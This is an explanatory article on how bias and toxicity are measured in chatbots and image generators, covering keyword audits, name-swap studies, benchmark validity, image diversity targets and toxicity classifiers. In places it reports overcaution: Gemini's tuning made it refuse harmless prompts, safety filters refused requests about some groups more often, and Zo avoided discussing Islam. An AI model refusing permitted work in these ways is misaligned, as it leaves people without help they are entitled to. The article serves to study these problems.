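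Vladimirova and colleagues conclude that both auditors would be technically correct, and that readers cannot compare such results unless they know how each auditor ran the test. The figures support this, but some of the contrast comes from the alarm rule. Words like "quiet" and "emotional" are more common in fiction, and the program counted them wherever they appeared, even in a description of a room. The audit had no prompts that left out gender and religion, which would have shown how common these words are anyway. An auditor who compared groups with each other would also rank the families differently. Workplace incidents would come out worst, with a gap of 11.5 points between the highest and lowest group, followed by stories at 9.5, profiles at 6 and memos at 3.5. The memos' clean result is also less certain than it looks, because with 200 responses, chance could easily turn a true rate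 of 5% into 4%.

Vladimirova and colleagues also ran a smaller test on a commercial model from the French company Mistral. They told the model that one of two people, Philippe and Elena, was a top manager and the other an assistant, and asked it to guess which was which. Some prompts added irrelevant details, such as that Elena likes birdwatching and Philippe does not like travelling. With these details and little randomness, 25 of 50 replies named Elena as the manager and 13 named Philippe. With more randomness, 13 named Elena and 14 named Philippe. The researchers call this a flipped verdict, but a difference of one reply is effectively a tie.

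The reasons the model gave are more striking than the totals. In response to one prompt, it described birdwatching as a local hobby when it chose Philippe, and as one that often requires travel when it chose Elena.

### What a bias score measures

Social scientists have long had to measure things that nobody can observe directly, such as the quality of a teacher. They call such a thing a construct, and they ask whether a measure of it is reliable and valid. A measure is reliable if repeating it gives similar scores, so the effect of changing the seed is a reliability problem. Construct validity is how well a measure captures the construct it is meant to measure. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2021) applied these ideas to the fairness of computer systems. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) explains that Jacobs and Wallach treat validity as a matter of degree that depends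 on context.

They divide construct validity into seven components, several of which *Gender Stereotype Reinforcement* (2020) restates as questions. Applying all seven to the count of 12 words shows how much a precise percentage can leave unsettled:

| Component | Question | The keyword count |
|---|---|---|
| Face validity | Does the measure look plausible? | Partly. "Submissive" suggests a stereotype, but "quiet" often does not. |
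| Content validity | Does it cover the whole construct? | No. It misses stereotypes in a plot or an implication. |
| Convergent validity | Does it agree with other measures of the construct? | Unknown, since the audit used one method of scoring. |
| Discriminant validity | What else does it capture? | Probably genre, and perhaps length, since the stories were longer than the other texts. |
| Predictive validity | Does it predict other things that it should? | Unknown. The audit did not study readers. |
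| Hypothesis validity | Does it fit what researchers already have reason to believe? | Partly. Muslim men had the highest overall rate, but Muslim women had the lowest. |
| Consequential validity | What happens when people use it? | A developer could pass by suppressing 12 words. |

Vladimirova and colleagues acknowledge that their count cannot detect implied stereotypes. They chose it because anyone can check it, and because using a second language model as judge would have added instability. The count suits their aim of showing that results depend on the test, but it would be a poor basis for deciding whether to release a model.

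Truong and colleagues trace many weak measures to a step that researchers skip. Following a scheme by Chouldechova and others, they divide measurement into four steps:

1. Contextualise: state what amount of which concept to measure, in which outputs and for which population. An example would be the percentage of stereotyped replies among homework answers for children in one school district.
2. Systematise: turn the vague concept into an explicit definition with parts that someone could measure.
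3. Operationalise: write the procedure for labelling and scoring replies.
4. Apply: run the procedure on a set of data.

In their account, researchers often go straight from the first step to the third. Their paper examines three published metrics, all presented as measures of stereotyping. Marked Persons counts the words that distinguish a model's descriptions of one group from its descriptions of a dominant group, such as "melanin-infused" in a description of a Black woman's skin. Counterfactual Sentiment Bias changes the group named in a prompt and measures how much more positive or negative the replies become. Psycholinguistic Norms averages the emotional scores that psychologists have given to individual words.

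These metrics can give different results for the same text. The sentiment metric may miss a patronising compliment because its tone is positive, while Marked Persons could catch it if its words appear mostly in descriptions of one group. The three metrics also use different scales, and no rule converts a count of marked words into a shift in tone. None of them includes a threshold for what level is acceptable. Truong and colleagues point out that this level depends on the use, since offensive replies 1% of the time might be tolerable in a general assistant but not in a mental health service.

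### Swapping names in real chats

Researchers invented the prompts in the Qwen audit. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024) instead used OpenAI's records of real ChatGPT requests to test whether the company's models treat users differently because of their names. First-person fairness means fairness to the person using the chatbot, whereas a loan model or a risk score judges someone other than its user. Names could affect real chats because ChatGPT can remember them, and at the time of the study it had access to the user's name in about 15% of chats.

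The researchers took the opening messages of English-language chats, removed personal information, and generated new replies as if the user had a different first name. They used only opening messages because a different first reply could have changed what the user wrote next. Another model, GPT-4o, then compared pairs of replies, one to a typically female name and one to a typically male name. It assessed whether giving the first reply to a woman and the second to a man would be a harmful stereotype, whether the reverse would be, or neither. The prompt did not show which reply belonged to which name. In early trials that included this information, GPT-4o labelled almost every difference as a harmful stereotype, and often did so again after the researchers switched the names.

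Replies also vary by chance, so a single pair proves little. Suppose a user asks for projects for "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. If the model picks each meaning half the time for everyone, a quarter of the pairs will give education to the woman and engineering to the man. Another quarter will do the opposite. The study therefore subtracts one rate from the other. For a prompt *x*,

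*h*(*x*) = P(pair fits the harmful stereotype) − P(pair fits its reverse),

and the overall score is the average of *h*(*x*) over many prompts. In the example, *h* is 25% − 25% = 0. If women get the education reply 60% of the time and men 40%, the two rates are 36% and 16%. Then *h* is 20%, the same as the gap between 60% and 40%.

The main analysis used 1.1 million prompts, sorted into 66 tasks such as writing a story. On a random sample of chats, the net rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 0.1% for all six models in the study. The rate was higher on some tasks. The oldest model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, exceeded 2% on story writing, while the other models stayed below 1% on every task. Eloundou and colleagues found no significant differences between groups in the quality of replies, including accuracy.

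They also compared models before and after reinforcement learning, the late stage of training that rewards preferred replies. Across four models and the tasks examined, bias was roughly 3 to 12 times smaller afterwards. In one example, the user typed only "44:4". Before this stage, GPT-4o mini's reply to a user named Melissa interpreted the figures as a ratio of adults to infants, while its reply to a user named Anthony related them to chromosomes and genetic algorithms. Afterwards, both users received the answer that 44 divided by 4 is 11.

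Everything depends on GPT-4o's judgment, which the researchers checked against human raters on replies to publicly available chats. The table gives the correlation between GPT-4o's ratings and the average human rating, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none:

| Comparison | Correlation | Same direction |
|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 0.86 | 90% |
| Asian and white names | 0.75 | 68% |
| Black and white names | 0.67 | 74% |
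| Hispanic and white names | 0.34 | 42% |

The last column shows how often GPT-4o and the raters agreed on the direction of a difference. This is a rough guide because many of the differences were close to zero. Even so, GPT-4o was a fairly good judge for the gender results but not for the Hispanic results. Models from other companies were no better overall, though the largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1 reached 0.69 on the Hispanic comparison.

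This is stronger evidence than the Qwen audit. Users wrote the prompts, so the results don't depend on the researchers' choice of prompts, which mattered most in that audit, and human raters checked the scoring. The study also answers part of the argument from populations and uses, because it samples from a specified population. Both studies found the highest rates in stories, so the Qwen figures probably reflect some real difference in how models write fiction, as well as the crudeness of the word list. An average over all chats hides that difference almost completely.

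The method also cannot detect bias that depends on how people write or what they ask about, though a chatbot can learn about users from these as well as from their names. It does not cover the people a reply describes, such as the subject of a reference letter, and it cannot show how the differences in replies affect people. The researchers warn that with hundreds of millions of users, biases too small for any one person to notice could still reinforce stereotypes. Outsiders can use the method but cannot reproduce the results, because the chats are private. OpenAI has kept testing for this kind of bias, and its system card for GPT-5.5, a much later model, includes a first-person fairness evaluation.

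### Do benchmarks predict bias in use?

Developers more often report results on benchmarks, which are standard tests that anyone can run. The Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, or BBQ, is a popular one that includes questions such as whether an unnamed girl or boy is better at mathematics. Google and Anthropic have tested models with it, and Anthropic reported that its model Claude 2 did better than Claude 1. The improvement matters only if models that do well on BBQ are also less biased when people use them.

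Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in Language Models*, tested that assumption for a different benchmark, which measures the association between gender and occupation. It gives a model the beginning of a sentence, such as "nurse is", and calculates how likely the next word is to be male ("he", "his", "boy") or female ("she", "her", "girl"). Lum and colleagues used 40 occupations, half with mostly female workers and half with mostly male ones. If *m* and *f* are the probabilities of a male and a female word, adjusted to add up to 1, their three metrics are:

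- Neutrality: the average of |*m* − *f*|, which is zero only if every occupation is evenly balanced.
- Skew: the average of *m* − *f*, which is positive if the model favours men overall.
- Stereotype: the average of *s* − *a*, where *s* is the probability of the gender that dominates the occupation and *a* is the probability of the other.

A model that makes nurses female and engineers male 90% of the time scores 0.8 on neutrality and stereotype but zero on skew. A model that makes both male 90% of the time also scores 0.8 on neutrality, but it scores 0.8 on skew and zero on stereotype. So even for one narrow bias, a developer has to decide which kind of imbalance matters.

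The researchers then asked nine models for longer texts about people in the same occupations: bedtime stories about a child who grows up to do the job, descriptions of imaginary customers for product designers, and short reading exercises for people learning English. They counted pronouns in each text to decide whether the main character was male or female, then calculated the same three metrics.

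The benchmark scores did not correlate significantly with the scores from the longer texts. The model that scored as least biased on the benchmark was the least biased in realistic use no more often than chance. The 2024 version of the study compared fewer models and took one of its short tests from another benchmark. In that version, the middle of three sizes of Meta's Llama 2 was the least biased on all three short tests. It was the least biased in only two of the nine comparisons on longer texts, one for each combination of metric and type of text. Picking a size at random would have been right in three of the nine on average.

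With only nine models, a correlation has to reach about 0.67 to be statistically significant, so the study could have missed a moderate relationship. It covers one kind of bias, and the researchers wrote the realistic prompts themselves instead of taking them from users. They did not test BBQ, partly because its multiple-choice questions are hard to turn into longer tasks. Lum and colleagues therefore conclude only that there is not yet evidence to justify treating standard benchmarks as reliable proxies for bias in the real world. In Jacobs and Wallach's terms, the predictive validity of these benchmarks is unproven, which is still a serious problem for a company that cites a lower score as progress.

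Perhaps more importantly, they found that results on the three realistic tests did not predict one another either, so a model that wrote balanced bedtime stories might still write unbalanced customer descriptions. This supports Anthis and colleagues' argument, though the two papers are not independent, since Anthis and Lum worked on both. If bias in one use poorly predicts bias in another, a model may have no general level of gender bias that a better benchmark could measure.

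### Disclosure and tests for particular uses

Researchers have responded with two main proposals. One is to make developers describe their tests in full, and the other is to test each use separately.

Vladimirova and colleagues propose a Fairness Card, a standard form to accompany any generative system whose developer makes claims about its fairness. It would list the model's version, its intended uses, the harms and groups tested, the prompts and settings, the scoring method, any corrections and their drawbacks, and the plan for monitoring the system after release. It would also report refusals. Many audits discard these, so a chatbot that declines to write about some groups can look unbiased. The Qwen audit had almost no refusals, but the authors cite 2025 work by Khorramrouz and Levy, who found that safety filters refuse requests about some groups more often than others.

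Critics expect such forms to become a box-checking exercise, in which a company could fill in every field, cite the card as proof of fairness, and change nothing. The card could also make doubtful categories and proxies look objective. Vladimirova and colleagues reply that the card standardises disclosure and leaves the definition of fairness open, so that people can see where they disagree and repeat one another's tests.

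This answers the charge of false objectivity better than the charge of box-checking. A company that tested Qwen only with personnel memos could complete an accurate card and report that no group exceeded 5%. A careful reader would notice the missing stories, but many buyers and regulators would probably look only at the result. The paper concedes that developers can choose flattering prompts, and it recommends keeping the same prompts from one version to the next and reporting the worst group's rate with its margin of error. Those rules would make it harder to hide a decline between versions, but a company could still choose easy prompts at the start, so the card needs outside auditors who can choose their own prompts.

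Vladimirova and colleagues also argue that general safety training cannot be relied on to remove bias as a side effect, because it improves the average reply but can leave the worst-treated group behind. OpenAI's results are partial evidence against this, since reinforcement learning made one kind of bias several times smaller. But OpenAI could show this only because it measured that bias specifically, which supports Vladimirova and colleagues' larger point about evaluation.

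Tests for particular uses are better supported by the evidence. A company that sells bedtime stories can specify which people and which harm it is concerned with, and can count how often the engineers in its stories are girls. Anthis and colleagues and Lum and colleagues both recommend such tests. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) compares them with safety practice in other industries. Drug regulators require tests before approval and then collect reports of side effects. Such reports linked a COVID-19 vaccine to heart inflammation in young men, and health authorities changed their dosing advice for that group. By contrast, as of the end of 2023, fewer than 6% of generative AI evaluations took account of how people interact with the system.

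The main disadvantage is cost. Weidinger and colleagues report that running HELM, a broad set of benchmarks from Stanford, once on 30 models in 2022 required $38,000 in fees and 20,000 hours of computing on specialised chips. Tests with real users also need staff, and someone has to repeat them when the model changes. Anthis and colleagues hope that AI judges will make such testing cheaper, but they warn of "bias all the way down". GPT-4o agreed only weakly with human raters on Hispanic names, which shows that the danger is real and developers need to check a judge separately for each group.

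*Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (Raman, Shen and colleagues, 2025) divides responsibility for testing and disclosure between providers, which make a model available, and deployers, which build it into a product. Providers would study how their design decisions affect fairness and disclose whom they supply. Deployers would disclose information about their users and about how the product adapts to them, and would test the product in its setting. The paper does not prescribe fair outcomes, such as a limit on the gap between groups, because the right outcome depends on the use.

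This division suits a bank or a hospital that builds a product on someone else's model. It helps less with a general chatbot such as ChatGPT, where one company is both provider and deployer and there is no fixed list of uses. OpenAI's 66 tasks covered only about 30% of the prompts it sorted. For the rest, outsiders depend on what the company chooses to measure and publish. Raman and colleagues accept that gathering information does not guarantee accountability, and that disclosure may not prevent harm if the people affected have no means of redress.

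## Image generators: choosing who appears in the picture

A chatbot can write about a doctor without mentioning the doctor's gender or race, but a realistic picture of a doctor almost always suggests both. An image generator therefore produces some mix of men and women and of racial groups over thousands of pictures, whether or not its developer chose that mix. Researchers can measure the mix and retrain a generator to change it. Deciding what the mix should be is harder, as Google found in February 2024.

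### Gemini's historical pictures

At the start of February 2024, Google gave its chatbot Gemini the ability to make pictures of people, but it withdrew the feature three weeks later. The Washington Post's *Google takes down Gemini AI image generator* (2024) describes a widely shared post in which a user asked for a portrait of a Founding Father of America. Gemini drew a Native American man in a headdress, a Black man, an Asian man and another darker-skinned man, all in colonial-era clothes. Other users received pictures of racially diverse German soldiers from the Second World War. Brookings' *Rendering misrepresentation* quotes the Google co-founder Sergey Brin: "We definitely messed up on the image generation."

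Raghavan (2024), a Google senior vice president, explained the failure in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. The feature ran on the Imagen 2 model. Google had tuned it to avoid violent or sexually explicit images and depictions of real people. It had also tuned it to show a range of people, because Gemini has users all over the world, and someone who asks for football players probably doesn't want them all to have the same ethnicity. Raghavan attributed the failure to tuning that "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range" and to the model becoming so cautious that it refused some harmless prompts.

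Raghavan did not say what the tuning consisted of, and Google declined to answer the Post's questions. Margaret Mitchell, who had co-led Google's Ethical AI team, suggested two possibilities to the newspaper. Google might have added hidden words to users' prompts, so that "portrait of a chef" became "portrait of a chef who is Indigenous". Or it might have generated more pictures than it displayed and moved those with darker skin to the front. The first idea has a precedent, since OpenAI announced in July 2022 that it had changed its generator DALL-E to "more accurately reflect the diversity of the world's population". A press report in the AI Incident Database also favours the first idea, but it relies partly on the weak evidence of someone who claimed to have persuaded Gemini to describe its own workings. It is also unclear how often the problem occurred. Shortly before the shutdown, a Post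 reporter asked Gemini for pictures of several kinds of people, including an engineer, a teacher and a handsome man, and it drew white people each time.

### Training a generator towards a target

"Show a range of people" has an exact counterpart. A developer chooses a target distribution, such as half men and half women, measures how far the generated pictures are from it, and trains the generator to reduce the distance. Shen, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Finetuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Fairness*, did this a few months before the Gemini incident and called it distributional alignment. One round of training works as follows:

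1. The generator makes a batch of pictures for one prompt, such as "a photo of the face of a librarian, a person".
2. A classifier, a separate model that sorts faces into groups, estimates the probability that each face belongs to each group.
3. An algorithm gives every picture a target label, so that the batch as a whole fits the target distribution with as little change as possible. If 20 of 24 faces look male and the target is half and half, it relabels about eight of them as female, starting with those that the classifier was least sure were male. It skips borderline cases.
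4. Training adjusts the generator so that the classifier will agree with the new labels. Extra penalties discourage other changes to the picture and unrealistic faces.

The researchers applied this to Stable Diffusion 1.5, a freely available generator. They trained it on 1,000 occupations and tested it on 50 others, with equal shares as the target for two genders and four racial groups. Their bias score is the average gap between the shares of any two groups, so for gender it is simply the gap between men and women. The maximum in the table is the score when every picture shows the same group:

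| | Before | After | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender (2 groups) | 0.67 | 0.16 | 1 |
| Race (4 groups) | 0.42 | 0.09 | 0.5 |
| Gender and race combined (8 groups) | 0.21 | 0.06 | 0.25 |

A gender score of 0.67 means a split of about 84 to 16, and 0.16 means about 58 to 42. Some of the remaining gap is noise, because with the 60 to 160 pictures per occupation in the study, even a perfectly balanced generator would score about 0.06 to 0.10 by chance.

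The training corrects only the attributes included in the target. When Shen and colleagues trained for race alone, the race score fell to 0.12, but the gender score ended at 0.74, slightly above where it had started. Training for gender and race together unintentionally reduced the proportion of older people from 20% to 15%. The researchers then added a target of 25% older people and reached 24.8%. The effect was weaker on prompts unlike those used in training. On 40 prompts from real image captions, such as "A philosopher reading. Oil painting.", the race score fell only from 0.39 to 0.30.

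*Training-Free Debiasing of Diffusion Models via CLIP-Guided Denoising Optimization* (2026) points out that outsiders cannot apply this kind of training to closed commercial models, because it requires access to the model's parameters. Several newer methods therefore leave the model unchanged. *Embedding Arithmetic* (2026) tested one of them on FLUX, a more recent generator. FLUX's normal output was still severely skewed by gender for jobs such as carpenter and judge, and the method made it more diverse.

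Commercial generators also still have strong defaults. For *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestrio (2026) made 3,200 pictures with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5, using prompts such as "a person, photorealistic". More than 96% of the people looked white. Google's model drew mostly women and OpenAI's drew mostly men. Google had apologised two years earlier for showing too wide a range of people, but this model showed hardly any range of skin tone when the prompt left the choice open.

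### When the classifier is wrong

Nearly all of these figures come from classifiers, whose mistakes don't cancel out. Suppose a generator makes 500 pictures of group A and 500 of group B, and a classifier recognises A correctly 98% of the time but B only 80% of the time. It labels 490 of the A pictures as A, but also 100 of the B pictures. The count is 590 to 410, so a balanced generator appears to favour A by 59% to 41%.

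The error could also distort training. A developer who trained the generator until this classifier counted equal numbers of A and B would end up with images that were actually about 38% A and 62% B.

Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung (2023), in *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models*, proposed a correction called CLEAM, for Classifier Error-Aware Measurement. Let *p* be the true share of group A, and let *a* and *b* be the classifier's accuracy on A and on B. The measured share *m* is then

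*m* = *p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *b*).

Solving for *p* gives the correction:

*p* = [*m* − (1 − *b*)]/[*a* − (1 − *b*)] = (0.59 − 0.20)/(0.98 − 0.20) = 0.50.

To test CLEAM, Teo and colleagues paid people to label about 9,000 faces from StyleGAN2, an older face generator. The labelers classed 64.2% of the faces as women. A classifier with an average accuracy of 97% put the share at 61.0%, and CLEAM corrected this to 63.8%, cutting the relative error from 4.98% to 0.62%. A worse classifier put the share at 53.2%, which would have made the generator look almost balanced, and CLEAM corrected this to 63.6%. Teo and colleagues point out that some earlier papers had reported fairness improvements of 0.32% to 2.35%, less than the error of even the best classifier in this test.

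CLEAM handles only two groups at a time and requires the classifier's accuracy for each. Researchers usually measure that accuracy on real photographs. If the classifier in the example recognised only 70% of *generated* pictures of group B, CLEAM's estimate for a balanced generator would still be 56 to 44. Teo and colleagues found that accuracy on real photographs was a good approximation for the generators they tested, but training a generator against a classifier can make the approximation worse. When Shen and colleagues retrained the part of the model that produces the picture, instead of the part that processes the prompt, the classifier labelled some faces as the intended gender even though they still looked like the other gender to people.

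The correction also relies on predefined categories. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their method leaves out non-binary people and people of mixed race, and may marginalise anyone with unusual features. In *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Modelling*, Teo (2024) sees a need for methods that don't use classifiers. Even an accurate count may not match what users perceive as bias. *BAFIS* (Klassert, Ulges and Fu, 2026) compared five generators and found that standard metrics correlated only partly with users' ratings.

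### Four targets for two prompts

Shen and colleagues let the developer choose the target, and their mathematics works equally well for any choice. Four candidates come up often. They give very different instructions for a present-day chief executive and for a soldier in 1943:

| Target | "A CEO in the United States" | "A soldier in 1943" |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 50% women | 50% women, which is wrong for every army of the time |
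| Real-world shares | 33.0% women (chief executives) or 49.8% (residents) | Today's figures describe the wrong period |
| Historical accuracy | Not relevant, since the prompt names no period | Depends on the army |
| The user's intent | Depends on the purpose, such as a recruitment brochure or an article about boardrooms | Usually accuracy, but perhaps an alternative history |

The figures for chief executives come from *Who Should Be Generated?*, in which Zheng, He and colleagues (2026) studied the choice of target using language models instead of image generators. They asked six models to invent an American CEO, 30 times each, and between 77% and 100% of the characters were women. That is too many by any of the three percentages. But a generator that drew 40% women would be seven points above the workforce figure and ten below equal shares, and further measurement would not show which target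 was right.

Zheng and colleagues argue that anyone who sets a target must defend it by saying what the pictures or characters are for, whose representation counts, how much weight each person gets, and which data to use. They reject the workforce figure as a default because it reflects past barriers to education and promotion, including discrimination. It would suit a simulation meant to match the actual workforce. For general use they prefer the resident population, with every resident counting equally. A critic could reply that pictures in which half of all CEOs are women hide a real inequality. Zheng and colleagues claim only to have shown what defenders of a target must justify, not to have found a universal one.

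When each racial group gets an equal share of the pictures, the result depends on how the groups are defined. Shen and colleagues combined white, Middle Eastern and Latino people into one of their four racial groups, because classifiers struggled to tell some groups apart. With equal shares, that combined group gets 25% of the pictures. If the three populations were counted separately, there would be six groups, and the three would together get 50%.

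Real-world shares can be just as ambiguous. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (Gupta and Brown, 2026) uses 46% as the share of women among American cleaners, an average of about 29% for janitors and 89% for maids and housekeepers. The choice of figure mattered little here because the generators tested drew only 8% to 20% women, which is below even the share for janitors. It would matter for a generator that drew 60%, which is too many women compared with the average but too few compared with the share for maids and housekeepers.

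The target can even decide whether the technology is improving. Gupta and Brown made 8,000 pictures of people in 20 occupations with four generations of Stable Diffusion. They used five wordings of each prompt, because results vary with the wording as they do for chatbots. These are their averages, in percentage points:

| | SD 1.5 | SD 2.1 | SDXL | SD 3 Medium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from equal shares | 28.9 | 31.5 | 32.5 | 29.1 |
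| Shortage of women compared with the workforce | 27.1 | 27.6 | 31.2 | 20.4 |

SD 3 Medium, the newest of the four models, is clearly the best at matching each job's actual gender shares, but it is no closer to an even split than the oldest model. It drew mostly women in seven of the ten jobs that Gupta and Brown class as historically female, which brings it closer to the workforce but not necessarily to equal shares. A human reviewer checked the classifier on only 50 pictures, too few to estimate its accuracy for each gender, though classifier error is unlikely to explain gaps this large.

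A picture of an invented CEO can show a man or a woman without being wrong, so bias appears only across many pictures. But a single picture of a German soldier in 1943 can be wrong by itself. If Google had trained Gemini to show each group equally often for every prompt, and Gemini had done so perfectly, the measured distance from the target would have been zero, but Gemini would still have drawn the soldiers that embarrassed the company.

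Historical accuracy isn't always obvious either. The prompt "a soldier in 1943" could describe someone in the British Indian Army or in the Soviet army, which had women snipers. The Post noted that some of the pictures critics mocked were less absurd than they seemed. For example, Gemini drew a Black woman as a Viking, and there is archaeological evidence of Black people in Viking-era Britain.

### Making the target depend on the prompt

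A developer can set each group's share according to the prompt, using a range of people for football players and the historical record for the Founding Fathers. Google's explanation implies this remedy, since Raghavan wrote that prompts about particular historical contexts should get accurate answers. Some of Gemini's critics wanted the same thing. One person who posted the images of German soldiers, quoted in a report on downes.ca, thought it was good to portray diversity "in certain cases" but objected that Gemini did so without nuance.

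Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested a version of this remedy in *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*. They compiled 756 examples of groups who took part in historical events, with the races or genders involved, and asked DALL-E 3 to draw them. One measure was how often the pictures correctly showed which of seven racial groups were present. DALL-E 3 scored 64.9% with a plain prompt and about 56% when the prompt also asked for diversity. They then had a language model consult Wikipedia and add the relevant facts to the prompt, which raised the score to about 69%.

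The facts more than offset the damage, but the pictures were still wrong about roughly two of the seven groups. Even with the plain prompt, the pictures contained on average at least one racial group too many, though classifier mistakes may account for some of that. Conditional targets therefore help with historical prompts but don't yet make the pictures reliable.

*Who Defines Fairness?* (Nizam and Davis, 2026) describes a system that lets the user choose a target of equal shares, real-world statistics or a custom mix. A language model looks up the statistics, reports its sources and confidence, and writes a separate prompt for each group. If the target for doctors is 55% white, about 55 of 100 prompts will specify a white doctor. For a prompt such as "a happy person", which has no relevant statistics, the system uses equal shares of six skin tones. In tests on 36 prompts, skin tones shifted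 in the direction of the chosen target. Anyone can compare the declared target with the result, which was impossible with Gemini's hidden tuning. Nizam and Davis say that they do not determine the correct target, and that their system does not prevent a biased one.

Conditioning on the prompt works best where people already agree on the answer and the generator lacks the facts, as with the German soldiers. With the CEO, people disagree about which figure is relevant. A language model can look up both the 33.0% and the 49.8%, but the prompt doesn't specify which to use, and a user who wants one picture has probably never thought about it. The company that runs the generator has to choose the default that such users will get.

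## Toxicity scores and the detection of dangerous conversations

A single cruel or reckless message can harm the person who reads it, so developers need to score each text separately, whereas a skewed mix of pictures becomes visible only across many images. For most of the past decade, researchers scored texts with toxicity classifiers, models that estimate how likely readers are to find a comment offensive. More recently, OpenAI has estimated how often ChatGPT users show signs of suicidal thinking, psychosis or unhealthy attachment to the chatbot, and how often the chatbot replies as it should. Better software alone won't make such scores exact, because people disagree about what is harmful, the most serious cases are too rare to count easily, and the same words can harm in one setting and help in another.

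### How ratings become a score

The best-known toxicity classifier is Perspective API, which the Google subsidiary Jigsaw has offered for free since 2017. Publishers such as the New York Times adopted it for their comment sections, and at its peak it handled 500 million requests a day. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines toxicity as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment" that will probably make someone leave a discussion.

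Toxicity scores come from people's ratings. VentureBeat's *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI that detects toxic* describes a large set of comments, each of which Jigsaw showed to between 3 and 10 people. A classifier learns from such ratings to predict what share of people would call an unrated comment toxic. If seven out of ten would, the score should be about 0.7. More readers would probably object to a comment that scores 0.9 than to one that scores 0.6, but the higher-scoring comment isn't necessarily nastier.

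Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, found two problems with this scheme. Jigsaw's public definition requires a comment to be both rude and likely to drive people away, but its instructions let raters apply the label for either reason. Jigsaw also adjusted the scores to fit a collection in which half the comments are toxic, unlike any real website. In such a collection, a score of 0.7 means odds of 7 to 3 that a comment is toxic. On a site where only 1 comment in 100 is toxic, the same score means odds of 7 to 297, or about 2%. Earlier researchers had treated the score as a plain probability, which is valid only if about half their texts are toxic.

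### From comments to language models

Perspective scores one text at a time, so measuring a language model also requires a rule for choosing texts and combining their scores. Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020), in *RealToxicityPrompts*, supplied the rule that many later studies used. They took 100,000 sentences from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, with 25,000 from each quarter of Perspective's scale, and cut each sentence in half. A language model then continued the first half 25 times, writing up to 20 words or word fragments each time, and Perspective scored the results. The researchers reported two metrics:

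- Expected maximum toxicity: the highest of the 25 scores, averaged over all prompts.
- Toxicity probability: the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 continuations scored 0.5 or more.

Given non-toxic prompts, OpenAI's GPT-2 had an expected maximum toxicity score of 0.51 and a toxicity probability of 48%. The much larger GPT-3 did no better, at 0.52 and 50%. Some of the prompts that led to the most toxic output looked harmless and ended in a phrase such as "full of".

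Scoring a model by the most toxic of 25 continuations detects rare toxic outputs that an average would hide, but it also makes the score more sensitive to the classifier's false positives. If a model never wrote anything toxic and the classifier wrongly flagged 1% of harmless continuations, the model's toxicity probability would still be 1 − 0.99²⁵, or about 22%. Gehman and colleagues' own judgments matched Perspective's on 80% of 100 texts by GPT-2 and 88% of texts by people.

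### What the 2021 studies found

Within a year, researchers had pushed these scores close to zero. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), Welbl, Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind used a model with 1.4 billion parameters, small by later standards. In the strictest version, they removed every training document with a Perspective score above 0.05, leaving only 22% of the documents. They also had the model generate up to four continuations of each prompt and used a second classifier to pick an acceptable one. Together these steps cut the toxicity probability from 44% to 1% on non-toxic prompts, and from 87% to 8% on toxic ones.

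The researchers then asked people to rate 300 continuations from each version of the model, with at least three raters for each text. On average the human ratings improved too, roughly in line with Perspective's scores. But among texts that Perspective scored above 0.75, most of those from the strongly detoxified models were false alarms. In the version with the strictest training filter, 30% of the continuations that scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay". As truly toxic text became rarer, the classifier's mistakes made up more of the remaining high-scoring text, so pushing the score down further might have removed mostly harmless text.

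Detoxification also made the model worse at predicting text, some kinds more than others. Beforehand, it predicted sentences about male and female actors equally well, but afterwards it did worse on those about female actors. Its predictions also worsened more for text about minority ethnic groups than for text about European Americans, and more for tweets in African-American English than for tweets in the English more typical of white Americans.

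Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, found the same pattern in GPT-2. They measured perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain about each next word as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely ones. One method, which steers the model away from toxic text as it writes, multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on non-toxic tweets in white-aligned English and by 4.3 on tweets that mentioned a minority identity, such as "gay" or "Muslim". When they increased the strength of another detoxification method, the ratio of perplexity on African-American English to perplexity on white-aligned English rose from about 3 in the original GPT-2 to almost 400 at high strength.

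Xu and colleagues trace the damage to the ratings. Raters who don't know African-American English often mistake it for abuse. Many toxic comments also attack minorities, so words for those groups appear more often in toxic comments than in harmless ones. A classifier trained on such data associates the dialect and the identity words with toxicity, and a developer who uses it to clean up a model removes both along with the insults. Microsoft's chatbot Zo, for example, would discuss Christianity but not Islam.

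Some of the increase in perplexity probably came from testing on tweets after training on news comments. Current chatbots are also far larger and are trained differently, so these figures are not a reliable guide to how they behave. The studies still matter because they show that a score can improve while the system gets worse for the people it was supposed to protect.

### The end of Perspective

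Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* sets 31 December 2026 as Perspective's last day and offers customers no direct help with moving to another tool. Jigsaw attributes the closure to advances in AI and falling demand for a separate toxicity tool.

Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that used or studied Perspective, and they describe the problems this dependence caused. Jigsaw retrained the classifier without numbering the versions. When other researchers rescored the RealToxicityPrompts sentences in 2023, about 10,000 prompts had gone from toxic to non-toxic and only 232 had gone the other way, which cut the number of toxic prompts by about half. The same update changed the ranking of 37 language models on a prominent benchmark, although the models' output had not changed. Quality also varied by language. Perspective gave an abusive Hindi word a score of 0.10 and the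 equivalent English insult 0.97.

Developers also used Perspective to filter training data and then to score the resulting models. If the classifier's errors removed harmless text about gay people from a model's training data, the same classifier would still give that model a good score.

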